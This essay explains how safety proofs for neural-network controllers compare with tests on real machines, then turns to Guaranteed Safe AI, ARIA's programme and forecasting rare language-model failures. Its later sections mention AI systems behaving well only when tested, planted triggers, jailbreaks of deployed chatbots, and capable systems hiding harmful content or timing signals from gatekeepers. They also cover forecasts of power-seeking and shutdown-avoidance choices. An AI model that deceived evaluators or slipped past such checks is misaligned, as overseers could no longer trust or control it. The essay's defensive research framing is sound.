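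The network's own bounds can be much looser than this. *RampoNN* reports an experiment in which a network stands in for an engine. With a network built from Bernstein polynomials, which are easy to bound, the computed reachable set had a volume 19% larger than the real one. With an ordinary ReLU network and standard tools, the volume was more than 1,000 times too large. Volumes exaggerate such differences when there are several variables, but a bound this loose is of little use in a proof. However, engineers must choose a Bernstein network before training, so it does not help with a controller they already have.

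Engineers can also train an ordinary network to be easier to verify. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports that such training made the computed reachable sets much smaller, with little change in ordinary performance. This brought the computed volume closer to the volume that sampled runs covered. The real volume lies between the two.

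In Xie and Alanwar's text classifiers without rotating states, ordinary training left a looseness of about 500 to 178,000, while training for certification reduced it to about 2 or less. In their first study, however, the certified networks were only 62% to 68% accurate, compared with 86% to 91% after ordinary training. A different training schedule later brought one type of network to about 84%. For a controller, training for certification also changes how the loop behaves, so a higher certified level may partly reflect a higher true level.

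### Disturbances that cannot change at will

A disturbance-level guarantee covers every disturbance sequence up to a given size, including many that would never occur. For example, the slope of a road cannot jump from one extreme to the other within a fiftieth of a second. An engineer who leaves out a known restriction like this will certify a lower level than the real system could support. Strictly speaking, this gap comes from the choice of allowed sequences rather than from the proof, since the true level also depends on that choice.

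How much a restriction helps depends on the loop. In the one-variable loop the worst disturbance is a constant push, so a limit on the rate of change gains nothing. With a factor of −0.95 in place of 0.95, the worst disturbance changes sign at every step. If the disturbance can change by at most a tenth of w_max per step, the worst it can do is alternate between w_max and 0.9·w_max, which moves the state to

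(1 − 0.95·0.9)/(1 − 0.95²) · w_max ≈ 1.49·w_max.

Without the restriction the figure was 20·w_max. The true level for a limit of 10 therefore rises from 0.5 to about 6.7.

A controller can also exploit slow disturbances by estimating them as it goes along. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, study a truck that follows a car over hills without knowing the slope of the road. The truck must keep a distance of at least 5 metres plus two seconds of travel, and h is the distance it has beyond that. An observer, a small program inside the controller, compares the actual change in h with the change that the model predicts and attributes the difference to the slope. If b is the slope's effect on the rate of change of h, the error in the estimate at time t is at most

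(|e₀| − b_h/k)·e^(−kt) + b_h/k,

where e₀ is the initial error, b_h is a bound on how fast b can change, and k is the observer's gain, which sets how quickly it corrects itself. The first term fades, so in the long run the controller only has to guard against an error of b_h/k.

In the example, the slope varies between 10 degrees up and 10 degrees down over 20 seconds. The steepest descent reduces h by about 3.3 metres per second, but the observer's lasting error is at most 1 metre per second. In simulation, a controller built for the worst possible slope kept the truck further back than safety required, and using the observer avoided most of that extra distance.

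The guarantee now depends on b_h as well as on the disturbance's size, so an unexpectedly abrupt change can invalidate it. The truck also has to start further back to leave room while the observer's estimate settles, by about 11 metres if the initial error is 10 metres per second. A higher gain would reduce the error that remains, but Alan and colleagues show that it can make the loop unstable if the truck responds to commands with a delay.

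Some disturbances are known before they arrive. A lane-keeping car can measure the curve of the road ahead, so its safety analysis doesn't have to assume that the curvature can change arbitrarily at any moment. This removes false alarms caused by curves that no real road has, provided the car measures the curve correctly.

Better knowledge of the plant has a similar effect, because it reduces the dynamic uncertainty that a proof must allow for. When Wang and colleagues estimated the cart and pole's equations from data, the certified level rose as they collected more runs. With 100 runs of 30 steps each, it was close to the level they could certify with the exact linear model.

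### Measured gaps in failure probabilities

Some recent proofs come very close to simulation results, although they bound a probability instead of certifying a disturbance level. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) proves that a predator-prey model with a random disturbance stays within a required region for 50 steps with a probability of at most 0.8202. A million simulated runs gave 0.8141, with a sampling error of about 0.0004, so nearly all of the difference comes from the bound's conservatism.

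They needed a barrier function with many terms to get this close. A polynomial of degree 2 gave a bound of 0.9997, which is almost worthless, and the bound fell to 0.8202 only at degree 12. An older method gave 0.9445 at the same degree. In a second example, a random walk over ten steps, the new method gave a proven bound of 0.5141 with a polynomial of degree 14, while simulation gave 0.4794. Raising the degree makes the optimisation problem larger, and the number of terms grows quickly with the number of state variables.

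An upper limit on the probability of staying safe can show only that a system is dangerous. Xue and colleagues proved in effect that the predator-prey model leaves its region in at least 18% of runs. A difference of 0.006 is small compared with that failure probability. But in a proof that a flight controller fails with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹, an error of 0.006 would be six million times the permitted risk.

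## Whether the assumed bound and model hold in the real system

A disturbance-level guarantee holds for a real machine only if disturbances stay within the assumed limit and the machine moves as the model predicts. Sometimes physics sets this limit, since a motor has a maximum torque and tyres have a maximum grip. More often, engineers set it by measuring the disturbance and adding a margin.

### Where the number comes from

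Alan and colleagues followed their pendulum example with a full-size automated truck that had to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Their model assumed that the truck accelerates exactly as the controller commands. In simulation, the controller kept the required distance when the leading vehicle braked hard from 16 metres per second. On the real truck, the same controller failed consistently because the engine and brakes lag behind their commands.

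Alan and colleagues then treated the difference between commanded and actual acceleration as a disturbance. They thought a meaningful limit would be difficult to derive from the truck's mechanics, so they used their recordings. The largest recorded difference was about 4 metres per second squared, and they used their judgement to set the limit at 4.5 for the analysis.

They redesigned the controller with this figure and tested it on the truck at nine settings, with three runs at each. At one setting, the theory guaranteed that the truck would never fall more than 4.4 metres short of the required distance, and in the runs it always kept the full distance. At four other settings it fell short by up to 1.3 metres, which the guarantees for those settings allowed. The guarantees held at all nine settings, but three of the guarantees were nearly meaningless because they allowed a shortfall of more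 than 150 metres.

If the acceleration error could reach 6 instead of 4.5, their formula would give about 5.3 metres, up from 4.4. The recordings come from one truck without a trailer, so they are weak evidence about how large the error gets with a heavy load or worn brakes.

The limit on dynamic uncertainty can also come from data. Wang and colleagues set their bound Γ to the largest deviation among 100 resampled models, and said only that the true error stays within it with high probability. For any one number in the model, a 101st resample would have about a 1 in 101 chance of deviating further than the first 100. Resampling also shows only how much the fitted numbers vary between data sets, so it cannot reveal an error that all the data sets share, such as a kind of friction that the linear equations leave out.

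Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, checked a measured bound against later data. They used model ships in a laboratory pool to predict where another vessel could be over the next 2.5 seconds. In about 100 trials, they recorded each ship's motion and calculated the force that their equations did not explain. They took the smallest and largest values in each direction as the bounds on this disturbance. Two of 60 later trials with waves fell outside those bounds.

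That is about what one would expect. If the limits came from 100 trials in the same waves, a new trial would have a 1 in 101 chance of breaking each of the four limits on the forward and sideways forces, so 60 trials would break them about 2.4 times on average. To find a limit that a new trial breaks less than once in a billion times, the engineer would need about a billion trials. Unless physics or a generous margin justifies the bound, measuring it requires the kind of testing that the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

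### Proofs with a confidence level

If an engineer is 90% confident in a bound, a proof that relies on it can give at most 90% confidence from that evidence, however rigorous the mathematics. Some recent methods make this limit explicit. Liu, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation*, studied a seven-joint robot arm that must not reach past an imaginary wall. As with the truck on hilly roads, an observer estimates the disturbance, and the guarantee requires a bound on how fast the disturbance can change. Nobody knows that bound for a real arm with friction and an uncertain load.

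Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the limit during operation. At each step, a program calculates how fast the unexplained part of the arm's acceleration has changed over a recent stretch of time, and sets the limit at the value that 90% of these rates stay below. They point out that a limit known in advance would make the safety guarantee absolute, whereas the estimated limit gives a guarantee of at least 90%.

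The 90% applies to the limit at a single step, not to a whole run. The controller takes 1,000 steps a second, so the limit could be too low at about 100 steps every second. A guarantee for the run would need the limit to hold at every step, or an argument that briefly exceeding it does no harm. The method also assumes that the recent past resembles the present. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues hung a partly filled water bottle on the arm, and the unexplained acceleration began to vary much more. Just after such a change, most of the program's data still comes from before it.

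The experiments nevertheless show that the bound is useful. On the real arm, a controller that ignored the disturbance crossed the wall, and so did one that corrected for the estimated disturbance without allowing for errors in the estimate. The controller with the continuously updated limit stayed on the safe side and kept less unnecessary distance from the wall than versions with fixed limits.

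Another approach measures the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compute a limit on this gap that depends on the state and the command. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a dense set of sample states and run the simulator 1,000 times from each one with each possible command.
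2. Compare the average next state with the model's prediction.
3. Fit a function that lies above all these differences.
4. Raise it to allow for sampling error and for the states between the samples.
5. Design a controller for the simple model that tolerates any error up to this function.

The resulting guarantee was 95.95% for a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. An earlier version of the method assumed that the simulator always gives the same result from the same start. With that version's controller, the robot collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs, compared with none with the new controller.

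The 95.95% is the confidence that the function is large enough. Even when it is, the guarantee covers only the robot's average path, and a single run can deviate from it. The 1,000 runs without a collision are more informative about collision risk here. By the rule of three, they support a collision probability below about 0.3%, but only in the simulator and from the one starting position that Sangeerth and colleagues tested. They assume that the simulator closely matches reality and leave measurements on real machines to future work.

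### Verified cars in a real hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to steer a small racing car around a right-angled corner in a hallway, and they tested verified controllers on a real car. The networks' only input came from a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. A full scan has 1,081 beams, but the team's verification program could handle only about 40, so most of the networks used 21.

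The program proved that, for ten of the twelve networks with 21 beams, the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run from any starting position in a strip 20 centimetres wide. Ivanov and colleagues then built a hallway with the same dimensions as the model and ran each network ten times in two conditions, with most of the reflective surfaces covered and with the hallway left as it was.

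| Networks with 21 beams | Runs without a crash, reflective surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two unverified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The model assumed that each beam returns the distance to the nearest wall. When a beam bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor registers open space instead. With the surfaces covered, these faults were rare but caused the remaining crashes. Ivanov and colleagues regard this as a strong match between verification and safe behaviour. But the two unverified networks did just as well in that hallway, so the experiment doesn't show that the verified controllers were safer.

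In the unmodified hallway, every verified network crashed at least once, and one crashed in all ten runs. Networks that were harder to verify tended to crash more often. To limit the error in its calculations, the program split the starting strip into pieces, and it needed smaller pieces for networks that reacted strongly to small changes in their input. The three verified networks that needed smaller pieces completed 12 of 30 runs, while the other seven completed 52 of 70. The difficulty of the proof is a rough guide at best, though, because one of those seven completed only two of its ten runs.

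Once they knew the cause, Ivanov and colleagues could reproduce the crashes in simulation by removing five beams at random near the corner. Four networks simulated this way were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car, the same four had completed zero, four, nine and nine runs out of ten. The researchers could not train a network that handled the missing beams.

Later hardware experiments show the benefit of allowing for a measured disturbance. In the ship experiments, one vessel had to notice another on a collision course and steer away. Dietrich and colleagues tested three ways of raising the alarm, with 40 encounters each. Predicting a single path for the other ship led to five collisions, while considering every position it could reach under the measured disturbances led to none. A common rule based on the time until the ships are closest led to one collision, but 40 encounters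 are too few to show a real difference between one collision and none.

### From the proof to the code that runs

A proof can also be correct about the plant and still miss the program inside the controller. Most proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, while a computer rounds numbers at nearly every operation. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, show how this can matter with a robot that drives towards a wall. The robot is at distance p, can only move forwards, and picks a new speed v at least once every T seconds. The rule

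0 ≤ T·v ≤ p

keeps it from hitting the wall, and the proof is simple. But when the robot has reached the wall, the only safe speed is exactly zero, and the smallest rounding error upwards causes a collision. Stopping earlier only postpones the problem, because the robot can't reverse and the errors add up. If it may also drive backwards, it can correct them, and a rule with a small margin works.

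An earlier proof for a car's cruise control, a more realistic case, had the same weakness. It allowed the car to wait until full braking would only just avoid a crash, so any error that made the braking slightly weaker would break the guarantee. Teuber and colleagues revised the rule to leave a margin and proved the new version. They then verified an existing network against the revised rule in about nine minutes, compared with two minutes for the proof that ignored rounding. They also verified two collision-avoidance networks that had previously passed only under exact arithmetic.

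Rounding is usually the easiest of these errors to handle, because engineers can calculate a limit on it. In the one-variable loop, a rounding error of at most 0.001 per step acts like a small extra disturbance and lowers the certified level from 0.5 to 0.499. For the robot at the wall, Teuber and colleagues proved that a suitable controller tolerates speed errors of up to 0.25, while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic produces errors of about five millionths. They could therefore use arithmetic with at most 17 bits, which cut the calculation from 68 clock cycles to 30. Rounding needs more care when a network chooses among a few fixed actions, because a tiny error near the boundary between two actions can change the choice.

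The programs that produce the proof can contain errors too. Teuber and colleagues used KeYmaera X, which passes some of its algebra to the commercial program Mathematica. Their network verifier calls three further programs, and two more turn the verified network into a circuit design. A mistake in any of these eight programs could produce a false proof or a circuit that doesn't match the proof. Verifiers themselves usually calculate with rounded numbers, so the upper bound they compute for a network's output can be slightly below the true maximum unless they round outwards at every step. Rushby's estimate of the doubt due to such bugs is 10⁻⁵, which is low but still 10,000 times the aviation figure.

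Sometimes a number used in the method is only an estimate. When Wang and colleagues compared their algorithm with the small-gain method, they estimated the network's ratio of output to input from samples. Sampling can miss the inputs where this ratio is largest, so they acknowledged that the small-gain result was not strictly a certificate. The estimate did not affect their own algorithm, and it made the comparison more favourable to the small-gain method. But an engineer who used such an estimate in a real safety case would have a proof that depends on an unverified number.

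Littlewood and Strigini wanted engineers to pool their experience, and to find ways around the commercial incentives for secrecy, to supply the missing figures on how often proved properties turn out false. The racing-car experiment is a small example of such a record. In the unmodified hallway, a proved property turned out to be false for all ten networks. The record would need to give the cause of each failure, because a wrong sensor model calls for better measurements, while a bug in a verifier casts doubt on every proof that relied on it.

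### Errors that proofs and simulations share

Simulation is open to the same failures as proof, because a simulator also depends on a model. The first truck controller passed its simulations and then failed on the road. A billion simulated laps of the hallway would not have revealed the racing car's crashes if the simulator had returned the right distance for every laser beam. Only tests on the real machine avoid this dependence on a model, but they are far too slow to confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

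Once engineers know what is wrong, they can add a complicated fault to a simulation more easily than to a proof, where the verifier may no longer succeed. Alan and colleagues fed the truck's recorded acceleration errors into their simulator and immediately reproduced the failures, much as Ivanov and colleagues did with the missing beams. In both cases, however, the engineers knew what to add because the real machine had already failed.

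A proof's assumptions have to be written down, so engineers can check each of them while the machine is running. This is an advantage over a large simulator, where similar assumptions may be scattered through the code. But the written list can still be incomplete. The lidar equations had no term for reflections, and a monitor can detect that kind of omission only by comparing predictions with measurements.

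### Monitoring the assumptions in operation

The simplest monitor calculates the disturbance from the machine's own measurements. In the one-variable loop, it is

w[t] = x[t+1] − 0.95·x[t],

and the monitor raises an alarm if the result exceeds 0.5. An alarm often comes early enough to help. Starting from zero, a constant push of 0.51 needs 77 steps to take the state past its limit, so a backup controller would have time to take over. If the state is already at 9.9, however, a single push of 0.6 takes it past 10, and the alarm comes at the same moment as the failure.

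A single measurement is not enough when the guarantee concerns probabilities. Certificates like those of Kong and colleagues require the expected value of a function V to fall over time, but V may rise at any given step by chance. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, present a monitor that accumulates evidence over many steps. It works like a gambler who bets that the certificate is wrong:

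1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each step, choose a stake between 0 and 1 from the results so far.
3. After the step, calculate a score that is positive if V changed by more than the certificate allows on average and negative if it changed by less. The score is never below −1.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + stake × score.
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

While the certificate's condition holds, no betting strategy can make the expected wealth grow. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and triggering a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

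One of their examples is a robot that moves towards a target in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance a quarter of the time. A slip has a score of 0.75 and a forward step a score of −0.25. With a constant stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the wealth stays the same on average. If the ground becomes slippery and the robot slips half the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If the robot slips 30% of the time, this takes about 470 steps even with the best constant stake.

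Giacobbe and colleagues found the same pattern. In one system, weakening the controller's commands by 5% broke the certificate's condition at every step. Even so, each of the three versions of their monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the 50 runs. When they weakened the commands by 20%, all three versions detected the problem in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 measurements. The version that gives more weight to earlier measurements from similar states did much better when the condition failed only in some places. In tests with 16 neural network controllers under changed conditions, it raised an alarm in 43% of runs, compared with about 11% for the other two.

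At 50 measurements a second, 2,264 measurements take 45 seconds, and a pole on a cart could fall in a small fraction of that time. Such a monitor is therefore better suited to detecting slow changes, such as wear or a gradual loss of heating power, than a sudden gust. It also doesn't determine what the machine should do after an alarm. A car can usually pull over, but an aircraft needs a second controller that can keep it flying in conditions the first proof did not cover.

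## Whether the argument extends to AI systems without an agreed model

A flight controller has equations of motion and disturbances that engineers can measure. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has neither. It takes in text and produces text, and the consequences depend on what people and other programs do with it. A software agent, which uses a language model to run programs and take actions, affects its surroundings directly, but nobody has equations for those surroundings.

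Engineers could define a disturbance size for text, such as the number of words an attacker may change in a request. A true level would then exist, because a request with at most three changes also has at most five. But the number of changes would be a poor measure of how much the meaning changed, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while rewriting every sentence may leave its meaning intact. *Science of Safe AI* describes a similar mismatch in computer vision, where researchers often test against small numerical changes to an image, although in practice the problems come from rain, fog or people altering the scene.

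For these systems, a limit like the pole's maximum angle is as hard to find as an agreed model. According to *Science of Safe AI*, formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because such properties usually have no formula. Harm also depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less damage than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

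Testing carries over more easily, since the rule of three needs only a source of requests and a way to judge the answers. However, it still requires just as many tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day, so a failure with a chance of one in a billion per query could happen daily. Users also change their requests when they learn what works, so past queries may not represent future ones.

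### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build what is missing. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee, in a form that others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

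For the cart and pole, the world model was the linear equations together with the bounds on the disturbance and the modelling error, the specification was the limit on the angle, and the verifier was Wang and colleagues' algorithm. Without a world model, a verifier can check which outputs follow from which inputs, but not whether those outputs hurt anyone.

The strongest form of the guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker form is a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a limit if it converges to the right value as computing time increases. This last form is close to simulation and, like importance sampling, can miss a whole region of failures for as long as anyone runs it.

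They consider testing alone inadequate for highly capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a trigger in a system that is cryptographically hard to find. And a capable AI system, unlike a gust of wind, might recognise a test and behave well only there, so even a very long record without failures could be misleading.

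### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to models, and that models of the physical world are too rough to support strong guarantees. Dickson's example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally checked the design of its onboard software, but that did not cover the landing or even a defective transistor in the computer.

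Nora Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. For the same reason, the engineer doesn't need the complete data on starting conditions that Dickson had claimed was necessary, if the model allows for a wide enough range of them.

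This is a good answer to the demand for exact models, but it leaves open how anyone would know that the 50-degree limit is right. For the automated truck, engineers chose a limit slightly above the largest error they had recorded. The racing car's model had no term for reflections. Engineers can always make a model safer by allowing more to happen, but they can't prove anything with a model that allows everything. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, wrote in a comment on Ammann's reply that it is "risible" to claim that sound models can also be tight enough to be useful.

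Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but a simulation with three extra springs was good enough to train a robot that could beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that the springs came with no proven limit on their error, so the robot is evidence that simple models can produce good performance, but it is little evidence about whether they can support guarantees.

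The sharpest disagreement is over machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson doubted that anyone could prove such a machine safe, because predicting whether a new virus harms people would mean simulating a human body. Ammann suggests a cruder check that compares every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and refuses the order if any pair might let the virus in. Like a proof method, this check is conservative, so it would also block some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that modelling biology this well would take something like a thousand years of progress.

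Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, avoids having to prove anything about biology. Experts would keep a list of approved sequences, and engineers would prove only that the machine makes nothing else. That is a property of a program and its hardware, so a proof is much more plausible. The machine's safety then depends on the list, which the proof doesn't cover.

Dickson also read the proposal as promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the specification can include a permitted probability of harm. That guarantee is more modest, but it requires a world model that includes probabilities as well as limits. When Katz and colleagues bounded the risk of an aircraft collision, they had to assume how often pilots respond wrongly. A similar bound for a chatbot would require assumptions about what millions of users do with its answers.

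### Designing systems so that they can be proved safe

Omohundro replies more broadly that engineers can design AI systems so that their behaviour can be proved correct, rather than trying to verify whatever developers build. Chip designers similarly follow rules that make a circuit's behaviour match its logical design. The central device is a gatekeeper, a simple program that blocks an AI system's solution unless it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. The system can compute the solution by any method, and nobody has to analyse its network, which Ammann largely agrees is intractable for large models.

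When an AI system controls a machine over time, Ammann proposes pairing it with a simpler, more cautious controller as a backup. The verifier checks, over as few as two steps, that the system stays in a region from which the backup can still recover. If the next steps would take the system out of that region, the backup takes over. This answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods, provided that engineers can find the region and prove that the backup works. They can do this for a car that can brake, but it is less clear what the backup would be for an agent that has done something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

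A very capable AI system might also hide something harmful in a solution that passes the check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system can then convey at most one bit of information, by answering or declining to answer. If 1,000 solutions were acceptable, its choice among them could carry about 10 bits. Commenters pointed out that the time the system takes to answer could also carry information, and asked how much economically valuable work has a unique correct answer.

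Design rules also tend to rely on the designer wanting the product to work. An engineer who wanted a bridge to collapse might satisfy every rule and still make it fall. Even the rules for chips have gaps. In the Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same memory cells until neighbouring bits flip, which a proof about the program's logic does not rule out. Supporters of proof see this as a reason to model the electronics as well, but each added layer requires its own assumptions.

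Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. It suits well-understood domains such as power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating because advocates cite closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that they are needed. The complaint is fair for chatbots but applies less to the gatekeeper, which would let a general AI system act only within a closed domain. That restriction would rule out most of what people now use such systems for.

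### ARIA's move towards software

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in mid-2024. According to *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the original aim was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

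Much of that plan has changed. The programme cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated team to train AI systems for modelling and proving. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that many of the required abilities would probably arrive without the team. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

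ARIA's programme then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects now share £22 million, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Existing projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their planned end. Dalrymple has become an adviser, and Ammann now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027. Ammann reports that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

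ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to a failure of physical modelling. The change does, however, move the work to an area where a model is easiest to agree on, because a programming language has exact rules and engineers can state precisely that a program must never write outside its own memory. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, software verified with this kind of proof withstood attacks by professional hackers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, but the proofs required enormous human effort.

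### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems are removing much of that effort. Ammann reported in early 2025 that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI theorem proving has advanced a long way since. A user doesn't have to trust the AI system that writes a proof, because a small program called a kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. Dalrymple adds that a kernel is harder for an AI system to cheat during training than a set of tests, because the proof has to hold for all cases.

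AI systems could help considerably in verifying the controllers from earlier sections. Experts had to find the envelope for the highway car and prove it safe, and AI systems can take over much of that search. They can also look for barrier certificates and redo a proof whenever engineers change the controller. Certified levels may therefore move closer to true levels.

By Rushby's estimates, most of the doubt about a careful proof comes from its assumptions and a small part from bugs in the proof program, so a perfect kernel would lower the total doubt only from 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. If AI systems also made it practical to prove properties of the code that actually runs, the total might fall to about 10⁻⁴. The rest is the chance that engineers proved the wrong thing, which the kernel cannot detect.

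Ammann expects the same shift, with trust depending mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and the programme is funding tools to help people review these. AI systems can also help, for instance by producing surprising cases that a specification permits. But Ammann opposes fully automating the world model, because a mistaken or deceptive AI system could then write the assumptions used to judge its own work. People still have to read the model and decide whether it describes the world, and this has not become easier in the way that proving has.

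### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Testers of language models can measure how close each query comes to a failure, which is an advantage over a tester who can record only whether a flight failed. A model chooses its words partly at random, so each query has some chance of producing a given behaviour, even if the model refuses nearly every time. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability, and they use the queries with the highest probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more queries.

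Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test set. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose that Q is 10⁻⁶ for one query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and the formula shrinks it by the same third for every further factor of ten.

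| Queries | Forecast for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 |

The forecast is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set. If the second value had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the figure for 100,000 queries would be about 50 times lower.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, were too low 72% of the time.

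They also forecast the chance that at least one of many answers would be harmful. This chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to elicit a harmful answer. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

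In another experiment, the model played an assistant under 100,000 sets of standing instructions and answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. When no test case had a probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 0.14, not much better than the simpler method's 0.18.

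Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. The forecasts also extend to at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in service would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query users send. For a risk near 10⁻⁹, a 20-fold error would matter less than an attacker who finds a new kind of request.

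### Estimating rare outputs from inside the network

Other researchers look inside the network for signs that it is close to a rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies small language models with one, two or four layers. It estimates how often a randomly drawn input makes a chosen word or piece of a word the model's top prediction, in cases where that probability is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

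In earlier work, Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling on the input text. For the rarest words, it often found no input that produced the word and estimated the probability as zero. Their alternative uses the network's activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a word. It splits each set of activations into a part that favours the target word and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder, so 10,000 real inputs give 100 million artificial cases. But the method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be, and it tends to overestimate rare probabilities.

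Parulekar and Liu apply multilevel splitting to the activations. They keep the activations closest to producing the target word, vary them, raise the threshold for keeping them, and repeat. If half pass at each stage, thirty stages can estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁹. The variations follow a distribution fitted to real activations, so an error in that fit affects the estimate, much as a wrong gust distribution would.

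Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. Wu and Hilton's measure gives a penalty of 94 to an estimate 100 times too low, but only 3.6 to one 100 times too high. The older method can score better on this measure because it tends to overestimate. When both errors count about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. In a safety case, as in a conservative proof, an overestimate is usually the better mistake, but neither method guarantees one.

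Rare behaviour is harder to estimate for whole answers than for single words, but the tester, unlike a flight engineer, can calculate the exact probability of each outcome. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word. For a fixed query, the tester can therefore calculate importance-sampling weights exactly, without guessing at a distribution. The rare answers are still hard to find. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers at once and use the network's internal signals to periodically shift computing effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare behaviour. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on both small and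 large models.

Ideally, the search would use the exact probability that each unfinished answer ends in the behaviour. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that, before the first word, this probability is the number the tester wants to estimate. The method therefore uses an imperfect substitute. It considers one fixed input at a time and is aimed at models that can act as agents. However, an agent's run also depends on what websites, programs and people send back, and the language model doesn't give probabilities for those responses. To estimate the failure rate of the whole run, a tester needs a model of the agent's surroundings, just as a verifier does.
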